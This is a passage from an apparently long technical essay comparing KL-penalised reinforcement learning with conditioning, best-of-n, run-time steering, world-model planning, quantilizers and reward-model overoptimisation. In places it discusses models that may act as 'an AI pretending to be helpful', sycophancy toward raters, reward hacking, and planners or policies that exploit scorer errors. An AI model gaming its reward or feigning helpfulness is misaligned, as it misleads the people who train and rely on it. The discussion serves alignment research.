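The proof is about the best possible policy, which gradient descent may not find and the network may not be able to represent. Dymetman shows both problems in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Its outputs are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string passes if its first and last digits match. About 35% of the original predictor's strings pass. The model being trained chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first digit when choosing the last.

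With a small enough β, this model learns to pass by repeating one digit. It writes 000, 111 or 222 97% of the time at β = 0.2, and 000 alone 97% of the time at β = 0.1. The predictor conditioned on passing would give about 49% probability to the six other valid strings, such as 010. Training the same limited model with the divergence taken in the other order can keep it much closer to this target, but it then passes only 39% of the time.

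When Dymetman let the model see both earlier digits, it could represent the target exactly. Gradient descent still collapsed to a single answer when β was small, because the steep early gains from passing led it there first. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β reduced the problem. The result of training therefore depends on the optimisation path as well as the target distribution, and the Bayesian description covers only the target.

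GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2" in the right format. Equal rewards should leave the original ratio between the two answers unchanged at any β. But all but one of the runs with the standard method collapsed onto a single answer, mostly "1", which was originally more likely. Part of this collapse might be correct if the original preference for "1" was strong, but any run that settled on "2" had missed the optimum. When they changed the reward so that the target gave both answers equal probability, many runs produced a nearly even mix. This supports Korbak and colleagues' advice to think about the target explicitly.

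Larger models also depart from the exact tilt. Dymetman describes growing evidence that reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards improves a model's first attempts, while its chance of at least one success in many attempts falls, sometimes below the original model's. The exact tilt could not cause this on the questions it applies to, because it raises the chance of passing each one, and a higher chance on one attempt means a higher chance of at least one success over many independent attempts. The trained models must therefore have become worse on some questions, either because training did not reach the exact tilt or because the tilt's effects did not carry over to the test questions.

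The equivalence also assumes a KL penalty. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models recommends removing it as too conservative. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues discuss stopping training early instead, which also limits the divergence, but they don't think the formal result holds then.

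### When the world is random

For a single piece of text, the output is the whole episode and the proof applies directly. For an agent that acts in a random world, conditioning and penalised reinforcement learning come apart. Levine shows that conditioning a whole episode on being optimal changes the probabilities of events as well as of actions, as if the agent could influence its luck. The value of an action in the conditioned model, with β = 1, is

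reward now + ln(average of exp(value of the next state)).

The exponential lets one excellent outcome outweigh many terrible ones. Levine corrects this by holding the world's dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change, which replaces the second term with the ordinary average value of the next state.

In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, full conditioning at β = 0.02 produces a policy that takes the gamble 94% of the time, whereas holding the dynamics fixed produces one that almost never does.

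Standard penalised reinforcement learning is the version with fixed dynamics, because it averages the reward over what the world really does. In a random world it therefore only approximates conditioning, and it is the more sensible of the two methods. This is awkward for anyone who prefers conditioning on safety grounds. It matters for language models once they use tools or talk to people, since the replies they receive are partly random.

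### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether real fine-tuned models resemble the mathematical optimum in the way that matters for safety. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that fine-tuning from human feedback produces a predictor with a particular condition built in, rather than an agent that pursues reward or some other goal. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that develops the conditioning view, distinguishes the theorem that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit from the hypothesis that practical training produces something best understood as a conditional model.

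If the hypothesis is true, developers can try to choose a safe condition and design a reward that selects it, but they may still get the wrong one. Rewarding helpfulness could produce a predictor conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the same rewards. Likewise, rewarding scenes that people find beautiful could select a sycophant who caters to the particular rater.

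Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They find it plausible because training begins with a model that is probably a predictor, and a KL penalty or continued prediction training should help keep it one. They also describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. A predictor of people must contain machinery for modelling how people pursue goals, and training might turn that machinery into the part that chooses the model's outputs. Alternatively, a complicated condition may take more information to store in the weights than a simple goal plus a procedure for working out what earns reward.

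They take collapse as evidence that fine-tuned models differ systematically from the theoretical optimum, possibly in more worrying ways too. But they also see a benefit in collapse, since a model that spreads its probability too widely will sometimes write things no human would.

Research from 2026 mostly discusses the persona selection model, which is closely related to the hypothesis and which *R²A* (2026) credits to Marks, Lindsey and Olah. According to this model, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training data, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes this as shifting weight among the characters without removing any, which is close to a Bayesian update over authors.

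Some results are consistent with this view. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, a model's Assistant can take on those characters' traits, although the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant. This makes sense if the model represents the Assistant as one character among many. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could detect emotional content from a network's internal activity, and found that they worked equally well on original and fine-tuned models. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model. It is weaker support for the conditioning hypothesis, because an agent built from the predictor's existing components would produce the same result.

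*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives evidence against the hypothesis that fine-tuning reweights existing characters. Fine-tuned models can recognise when they are reading text they are generating, while the original models can't. Reweighting existing characters doesn't obviously create this ability. But the original models might already have it and show it only under unusual prompts, so the evidence would be stronger if a thorough search for such prompts failed.

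None of these experiments distinguishes a conditioned predictor from a reward-seeking agent, since both could be built from the same characters and concepts. A more direct test would train a model with a reward that a simple condition explains well, such as "a careful accountant wrote this", and then place it where the accountant's likely behaviour and the highest reward differ. If the model kept writing like the accountant, that would support the hypothesis that it is a conditioned predictor. If it switched to whatever scored highest, in situations where training had never rewarded doing so, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

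## Choosing among outputs at run time

Best-of-n, guided sampling and planning select among a predictor's outputs at run time without changing its weights, so the question of whether fine-tuning turns a predictor into something that pursues reward doesn't apply to them. But all three are closely related mathematically to penalised reward maximisation, so they may share some of the danger of reinforcement learning, though not any that comes from the weight updates. Planning also fails in a distinct way when the predictor's forecasts are inaccurate.

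### Best-of-n, draw by draw

In best-of-n, a program releases the highest-scoring of n outputs. Of the three invented plans, plan C has the highest score, so the program releases it if it is drawn at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. The program releases plan A only if all n draws are plan A, which has probability 0.9^n. In the remaining cases, it releases plan B.

| n | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
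|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 4.56 | 5.91 |

Plan C's exact score makes no difference here as long as it is above 2. If plan C scored 20 instead of 10, the table would stay the same, but an exponential tilt with β = 2 would release plan C 93% of the time instead of 7.8%.

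Best-of-n is also limited to outputs it has drawn, so it can make a given output at most n times as likely as it was originally. If the predictor writes something once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 releases it at most once in a thousand runs, however high its score.

The last column of the table is a formula that researchers often use for the KL divergence of best-of-n. To derive it, let Q(x) be the share of the predictor's outputs that score no higher than x. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that the same output practically never comes up twice. Any of the n draws could be x, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so the probability of releasing x is

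q(x) = n · Q(x)^(n−1) · p(x).

The KL divergence is the average of ln[q(x)/p(x)] over the released outputs, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln Q(x). That average works out at −1/n, so

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers quoted this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest example has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double one output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises.

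They also show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the predictor's most likely output. The formula is nearly exact for essays at ordinary values of n, because any particular text is extremely improbable, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers. The three plans are closer to yes-or-no answers, since one of them has a probability of 0.9. For these plans, the formula is too high by half a nat at n = 10 and by 1.35 nats at n = 1,000.

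### A reward made of ranks

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) used this fact in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* to connect best-of-n with penalised reinforcement learning. They defined a policy's win rate as how often its output scores at least as high as a fresh output from the original predictor, and looked for the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from that predictor. This policy is an exponential tilt of the predictor in which the reward is the output's rank, Q(x), instead of its raw score.

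Best-of-n very closely approximates this policy. Its win rate is n/(n + 1), which is 91% with 10 draws and 99% with 100. At the same KL divergence, the ideal tilt's win rate is less than one percentage point higher. The gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows. These results assume that the predictor spreads its probability over a great many outputs, as language models usually do when they write at length.

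The formula for q(x) is also exactly an exponential tilt, with ln Q(x) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), because Q^(n−1) equals exp[(n − 1) · ln Q]. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived this in *BOND* and added a correction term for predictors that repeat outputs. Drawing more outputs has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty, so if KL-penalised reinforcement learning optimises outcomes, best-of-n does too.

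This reward is unusual, though, because the logarithm makes it fall steeply among the worst outputs and rise only slightly among the best. Plan B already ranks above or level with 99.9% of what the predictor writes, so plan C's 8 extra points amount to a thousandth in rank. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to exploitation of the score than ordinary RLHF. That is plausible for errors in the size of a score, but the reward doesn't protect against errors in the order. Plan C still ranks first, so it wins with enough draws.

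Computing also limits best-of-n, because a thousand draws take a thousand times as much of it as one. Training can remove that limit. Applying best-of-n to the outputs of best-of-n is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original predictor. Sessa and colleagues use this to train a model in rounds, each time to imitate best-of-2 of a recent copy of itself. If the imitation were perfect, the model would match best-of-1,024 after ten rounds and best-of-1,048,576 after twenty, while writing only one output per request.

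### Steering a run before it ends

A softer version of best-of-n picks one of the n outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes how this method relates to the others. As β shrinks to zero, it becomes plain best-of-n. As n grows with β held fixed, it becomes the exponential tilt that solves penalised reinforcement learning, so enough sampling can reproduce the ideal result of that training without any training.

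For tasks with many steps, it is wasteful to finish every attempt before comparing them. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, compare attempts along the way. They designed the method for models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface, where nobody outside can change the weights. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on many practice tasks, and train a separate value model to forecast, from any point in a run, how much reward is still to come.
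2. Start a new task several times in parallel, usually 15.
3. At chosen steps, have the value model assess each run so far.
4. Drop some of the runs with poor forecasts and replace them with copies of the promising ones, then let all of them continue.

The third step gives each run a weight, which changes over time according to

new weight = old weight × exp(V now − V before + reward received/β),

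where V is the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β). A run gains weight when its prospects improve. With a perfect value model and an unlimited number of runs, the surviving runs would follow the exponential tilt exactly. In practice, Hwang and colleagues used 15 runs and a value model trained on simple totals of future reward, so they only approximate it.

They tested the method on a simulated online shop (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The underlying models had already been fine-tuned, so none was a pure predictor.

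| Task and model | One run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

On WebShop, about six-sevenths of the improvement over a single run comes from keeping the best of 15 runs, and the steering adds the rest. Training the value model on outcomes also matters. When Hwang and colleagues asked a model without this training to judge how promising each run was, the WebShop score was 0.556, slightly below plain best-of-15. This fits the premise that doing reliably better requires information about outcomes.

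In the last row of the table, steering made things worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at the game that its practice runs gave the value model little variety to learn from, and that steering then dropped some runs that would have succeeded. Best-of-15 lets every run finish, so it can't lose runs this way.

They also compared the method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On SciWorld, both started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, and Agentic Monte Carlo overtook GRPO when given 25 runs per task. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, five runs were enough to beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

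These results are somewhat weaker than they look. In every test, the program chose its final run by the environment's own reward, so the last selection was free of error. A real online shopper has no such reward score for each basket. The GRPO scores in this comparison also come from another paper, and a trained policy normally gets one attempt at a task, not 25. Still, the comparison shows that selection at run time can match the performance of reinforcement learning when the score is reliable and it is easy to make many attempts.

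It must also be possible to discard attempts without consequences. Return conditioning was prone to gambling because it selected the action and then left the outcome to chance again. Here, as with the Outcome Pump, the lucky events have already happened in the selected run, so its score reflects them. This works in a simulated shop, where discarded runs have no lasting effects. If each run sent real emails or spent real money, the 14 discarded runs would have consequences too.

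### Planning with forecasts

A planner avoids this problem by trying its options in the predictor instead of in the world. It proposes sequences of actions, the predictor forecasts where each leads, and the planner carries out the one with the best forecast. Usually it carries out only the first part, observes the result and plans again. Researchers often call a predictor used this way a world model.

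If each forecast is an average over all possible outcomes, the planner won't choose an action just because it could get lucky. In the earlier choice between a safe 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, the forecasts are 0.9 and 0.1, so the planner always takes the safe action. If it instead imagined a single random future for each action, the gamble would succeed in one case out of ten, and the planner would then choose it.

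Ranking by forecasts has a different weakness. The forecasts at the top of the ranking tend to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and the predictor is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by 0.2, independently of the others. Its errors average zero, but the chance that it overrates at least one of the ten is 1,023 in 1,024, so the planner nearly always expects 0.7 and gets 0.5. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the second name to Smith and Winkler (2006).

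In that example, the planner overestimates the outcome but loses nothing by its choice, because all ten actions are equally good. The choice can be much worse when the predictor's functional form doesn't fit the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with one adjustable treatment and no noise, in which the treatment with the best predicted outcome has a true outcome of zero. With one choice of numbers, the model predicts that this treatment will achieve 90% of the best achievable outcome.

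The errors that matter most can also be hard to spot in advance. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) studied models that predict the screen in 26 Atari games. Most of the error in predicted return came from the few moments when a reward arrives or the game ends. A forecast can look right in nearly every frame but miss the contact between ball and paddle that decides the score.

### Plans that work only in the model

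Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this failure at each step of planning. In their main test, an agent has to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal shown in an image. The cross-entropy method, a common planner, draws 300 action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each ends, and keeps the 30 predicted to end nearest the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times. Tian and colleagues tested the current plan in the real simulator after every round.

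| Rounds of planning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The model rated the plans higher and higher over the planner's 30 rounds. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in those rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. In all of those 64 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the final plan with the earlier successful one, the model rated the final plan higher.

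They traced the cause to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but its recorded position changed by only one. The model learned both, so it predicted half the actual change in position, and the failing plans used actions that were too large. The model's ordinary test results did not reveal the mistake. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the same planner solved 82% of the problems, and its final plans failed on only 5% of the problems it had solved at some point during planning.

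The planner could exploit the predictor's mistake just by keeping the plans with the best predicted results. It didn't need a goal of its own or any knowledge of the mistake. At round 10, when two candidate plans differed in their predicted results, about 85% of that difference also appeared in the simulator. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was mostly selecting for errors.

Two obvious remedies did little. The model's own predicted score barely distinguished plans that worked from plans that failed (0.51, where 0.5 is guessing), which makes sense because the planner had already optimised that score. Limiting actions to the range in the training data lowered the failure rate from 52% to 37% on this task. The same limit made no difference on another task, moving a cube with a robot arm, because most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences the model mispredicted.

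A consistency check worked better. A small extra network estimates the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from that estimate. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

Replanning helped even more on this task. The standard procedure stops after 10 rounds, acts, checks where the agent ended up and plans again, and it reached 88% by the second plan. This is reassuring when the agent can recover from a bad plan, as a robot can after bumping into a wall, but less so when the first bad plan does lasting harm.

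The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, probably because its planner used a short horizon and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated how well its plans would do, by nearly the same amount, and a planner that combined sampling with a more aggressive search method exploited the model no more than sampling alone.

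*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to expect the problem to go away entirely. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that among all policies that can change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. It also proves that any such case can be rewritten as one of reward hacking, in which the world model is right and the reward is wrong. This supports treating planning and reward optimisation together, but the theorem shows only that a misranked pair exists. A planner might never encounter that pair, or might lose very little by choosing the wrong policy. The paper also gives a planning horizon within which large reversals can't happen.

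### When the forecast is right and the score is wrong

A perfect world model would still leave errors in the scorer. If the predictor correctly forecast everything plan C does but the scorer still gave the result 10 points, the planner would choose plan C every time.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) isolated this error by giving their planner the true simulator and a learned scorer. The planner takes the actions planned by a policy that imitates demonstrations, adds random noise to them to get 256 candidates, and averages the candidates with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). They point out that this weighting is the solution to penalised reinforcement learning with β = λ, applied to the candidates. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-n over plans.

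In one test, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One author compared 300 pairs of video clips to train a scorer, and when the author could decide between two clips, the choice matched the true ranking about 98% of the time. The imitating policy opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs, and the gentlest search opened it in all 20. At every tested λ of 0.1 or below, where the search against the scorer was much harder, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

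This complicates the point, made in the discussion of Veedrac's story, that part of the danger depends on where the candidates come from. These candidates were all noisy versions of what a competent imitator would do, and selection still picked bad ones. A predictor limits which outputs best-of-n can choose from, but this protects people only if the scorer can rank the outputs that remain.

### Whether planning counts as reinforcement learning

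World models used for planning often learn only to predict, like the predictors in this dispute. This raises the question of whether a planner built on one is an alternative to reinforcement learning or an example of it. The question came up in a discussion on the forum LessWrong about *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* (Leong, 2024).

The alignment researcher John Wentworth said there that he doesn't consider model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a model it has learned, to be reinforcement learning at all. He thinks any definition broad enough to include it is too broad to be useful. Steven Byrnes, who reviewed Soares's essay, regards it as a central example of reinforcement learning. He loosely defines the term as applying when outputs can be better or worse, but nobody can say even afterwards what the right output would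 have been, so the system has to explore. This definition includes programs that learn to win board games, with or without a learned model, but excludes language models trained only on text and exhaustive search in a simple, fully known setting.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Wentworth and Byrnes could agree on every fact about how a planner works and still disagree about what to call it. No experiment would settle that, because the name doesn't affect what the planner does.

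Byrnes has a more substantial reason for caring about the definition. People can roughly guess how a language model trained only on text will continue an ordinary text, but they have almost no idea what move a program like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, will make in a complicated position. If AlphaZero's methods produced a system as capable as a person, and it was set to work in the real world, people would find it just as hard to predict how it would go about its work.

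Another participant agreed that predictability is what matters but thought the label was a poor guide to it. On this view, the important thing is how much freedom the optimiser has. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, can find moves nobody expected, but the structure of chess prevents it from pursuing paperclips. Byrnes replied that a system with an open-ended model of the world wouldn't have such narrow limits. He thought a learner could have enough structure to work well and still find solutions its programmers had never imagined.

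The wall experiment supports the view that the label "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide. The world model learned from a fixed set of recordings, and the planner searched inside it without exploring the real environment. It is doubtful whether this is reinforcement learning by Byrnes's definition. Yet an unnoticed mistake in the data led it to produce failing plans that nobody had foreseen.

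Best-of-n has the same mathematical form as penalised reinforcement learning, but anyone who knows how rarely the predictor writes a certain kind of output can calculate a ceiling on how often best-of-n will release it. There is no such ceiling for a planner that invents its own candidates. People can predict only that it will do whatever its model and scorer rate highest, which on the wall task meant walking to the wrong side.

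## How strong the selection is, and when the score stops tracking the goal

Even if every scheme optimises outcomes, some may do so more strongly than others. A common reply to the argument is that a developer can select gently enough to get most of the benefit and little of the harm. To test that reply, we need to compare how strongly the schemes select and find where the harm begins.

### Strength in nats

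For a filter, the KL divergence from the predictor depends only on the fraction f of outputs it keeps, and equals ln(1/f). The divergence is 0.69 nats if the filter keeps half of the outputs, 2.30 if it keeps a tenth, and 6.91 if it keeps one in a thousand.

The table applies this measure to the three invented plans, from the weakest selection to the strongest.

| Scheme | Nats | Share of plan C | Average true value |
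|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 5 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 1.05 |
| Reward-weighted regression, one round | 0.04 | 0.9% | 1.08 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 2 | 0.28 | 7.8% | 0.28 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 1.53 |
| Best-of-30 | 2.05 | 3.0% | 1.60 |
| Keeping plans that score at least 2 | 2.30 | 1.0% | 1.88 |
| Requesting a return of 2 | 2.31 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.44 | 9.5% | 0.86 |
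| Best-of-1,000 | 4.56 | 63.2% | −5.59 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 1 | 5.67 | 87.4% | −8.58 |
| Requesting a return of 10 | 6.91 | 100% | −10.00 |

(The last row also describes a planner that can choose any of the three plans and takes the one with the highest score.)

The strength of selection matters. Best-of-n does better than the unselected predictor with 10 or 30 draws, worse with 100, and far worse with 1,000. But the stronger selection in the table isn't always the more harmful one. The tilt at β = 2 uses about an eighth as many nats as the filter that keeps plans scoring at least 2, yet its average true value is 0.28, compared with the filter's 1.88.

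This happens because KL divergence is an average, so even a huge change in the probability of a rare output adds little to it. Raising plan C from 0.1% to 7.8% accounts for 0.27 nats, which is nearly all of the tilt's divergence. Most of the filter's 2.30 nats comes from removing plan A, which is common and harmless. Judged by the effect on plan C, the tilt is much stronger than the filter, making plan C 78 times as likely rather than ten times.

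A tilt also depends on how large an erroneous score is, whereas the filter and best-of-n use only the order of the scores. If the scorer had given plan C a 3 instead of a 10, the tilt at β = 2 would release it only 0.3% of the time, and the average true value would be 1.13.

### A single enormous error

Buck had suggested that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't generally exploit errors in the score more than best-of-n does. In the thread under Buck's post, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan agreed, provided that the score contains no huge upward errors. Chan gave a starker example, with a million ordinary sentences whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000.

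If all the sentences start out equally likely, a filter that keeps only sentences with rewards above 99 lets through about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one. The adversarial sentence is therefore about one in 10,000 of the filter's outputs, and the ordinary outputs have an average reward of 99.5.

A tilt needs a β of about 21,700 to keep the adversarial sentence that rare, and at that setting the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.04. At a β of about 7,200, the adversarial sentence makes up half of the outputs, while the ordinary ones average only 50.12. Any setting that selects usefully among the ordinary sentences also makes nearly all of the outputs adversarial. Chan thought the right KL penalty would be very tricky to find, if it existed at all.

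Clipping the scores helps, as Chan also noted. If every reward above 100 counts as 100, the adversarial sentence scores no higher than the best ordinary one. But clipping requires knowing the range of genuine rewards, and it does harm where extreme outcomes are real. A trading program with clipped rewards, for example, would score a ruinous loss no worse than a large one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems about this kind of failure. It treats the score as the true value plus an error, and shows that the result depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as it does for financial returns. The paper's first theorem is that if the predictor's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an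 arbitrarily small KL divergence.

To see how, suppose the predictor's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Pick a very high t, and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to 10/t. Those outputs alone now add at least 10 to the average score, because 10/t × t = 10. The cost in nats is roughly

(10/t) × ln[(10/t) / (1/t³)] = (10/t) × ln(10t²).

At t = 1,000 this is 0.16 nats, and at t = 1,000,000 it is 0.0003. In the second case the policy behaves like the original predictor 99,999 times out of 100,000. Unless the true value is also heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes, so almost all of the improvement in the score is error.

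A limit on KL divergence therefore can't rule out this failure. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to raise the score and the divergence together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target.

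Another theorem in the same paper shows a related weakness in filters that keep only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true value of the surviving outputs falls back to the unselected average as the threshold rises. This happens because an output with an extremely high score is almost always an ordinary output with an extremely large error. Using only ranks protects against one extreme score among a million sentences, but not against extreme errors that are common enough to fill the top ranks.

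That failure is milder than selecting plan C. Selection stops helping but does no harm, because independent errors are no more common on bad outputs than on good ones. Selection makes things worse only when errors are correlated with harm, as when a plan scores well because it fools the scorer.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, harder selection raises the true value of the selected outputs without limit. This holds for a tilt, and for a threshold under a slightly stronger condition on the tail. Without independence, the result can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed and the errors average zero at every level of quality. The scorer rates outstanding and terrible outputs exactly, but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The very highest scores then belong almost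 entirely to overrated middling outputs, and the benefit of selection vanishes.

They also tested two real reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. The results on random strings of tokens were less clear for one of the two reward models. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing dramatic. A policy that wrote the best string found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about that reward model, but a stronger search might have found worse, and light-tailed scores don't show that the errors are independent of true value.

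### A ceiling on every cost

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to maximising. It limits the damage without requiring any knowledge of the errors. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is set to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

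A quantilizer starts from a distribution that people trust, such as a predictor of human actions. It ranks the outputs by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together have probability q, and draws one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best-scoring tenth of what the predictor would write. Of the three plans, B and C make up exactly that tenth, so the filter in the table is a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

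Each output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other output gets a probability of zero. No output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

average cost after selection ≤ (1/q) × average cost before selection.

The bound holds even for damage that nobody has specified or thought of. Suppose plan C does 10 units of damage each time, and the unselected predictor does 0.01 units on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can then do at most 0.1 units on average. With q = 0.001, the bound rises to 10, and the quantilizer reaches it because it chooses plan C every time.

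Chan brought up Taylor's optimality theorem in the same thread. If a developer requires that no cost become more than t times worse on average, a quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the highest possible average score. Since the cost could be "this particular output appears", no single output may become more than t times as likely. The best way to raise the score under that limit is to start with the top-scoring outputs and make each one t times as likely until all the probability is used up, which is what a quantilizer does.

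Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. A limit in nats gives no such guarantee, since plan C became 78 times as likely with a change of 0.28 nats.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in a hundred of the predictor's outputs would be a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may produce only catastrophes. The guarantee also applies to each use separately, so it offers little reassurance over many uses if a single occurrence of plan C is irreversible. With q = 0.1, plan C comes up 1% of the time, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 uses is 63%, compared with 10% for the unselected predictor.

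### Measuring the turning point

Finding out how hard people can select using a realistic score requires comparing the score with the truth, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected answers using a proxy's score, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. The language models writing the answers had already learned from human demonstrations, so they weren't pure predictors.

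In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the β of a tilt. A larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

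Larger proxies and more training data both allowed more selection before the decline. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, which agrees with the three-plan table. Both the improvement and the later decline take many more nats with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler, because training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes increase the KL divergence without selecting anything.

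The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap, but it reaches a higher gold score at its peak. This similarity is some of the best evidence for the argument that selection is reward optimisation in disguise, at least in how it exploits the score.

A commenter writing as davidad pointed out an obvious gap in the experiment in the thread under Buck's post. The gold model imitates people's quick ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how those ratings differ from what people would conclude after long deliberation, which is the more serious worry. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

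Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust a language model directly from human comparisons, without training a reward model first. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged the quality of the outputs.

### Choosing how hard to select

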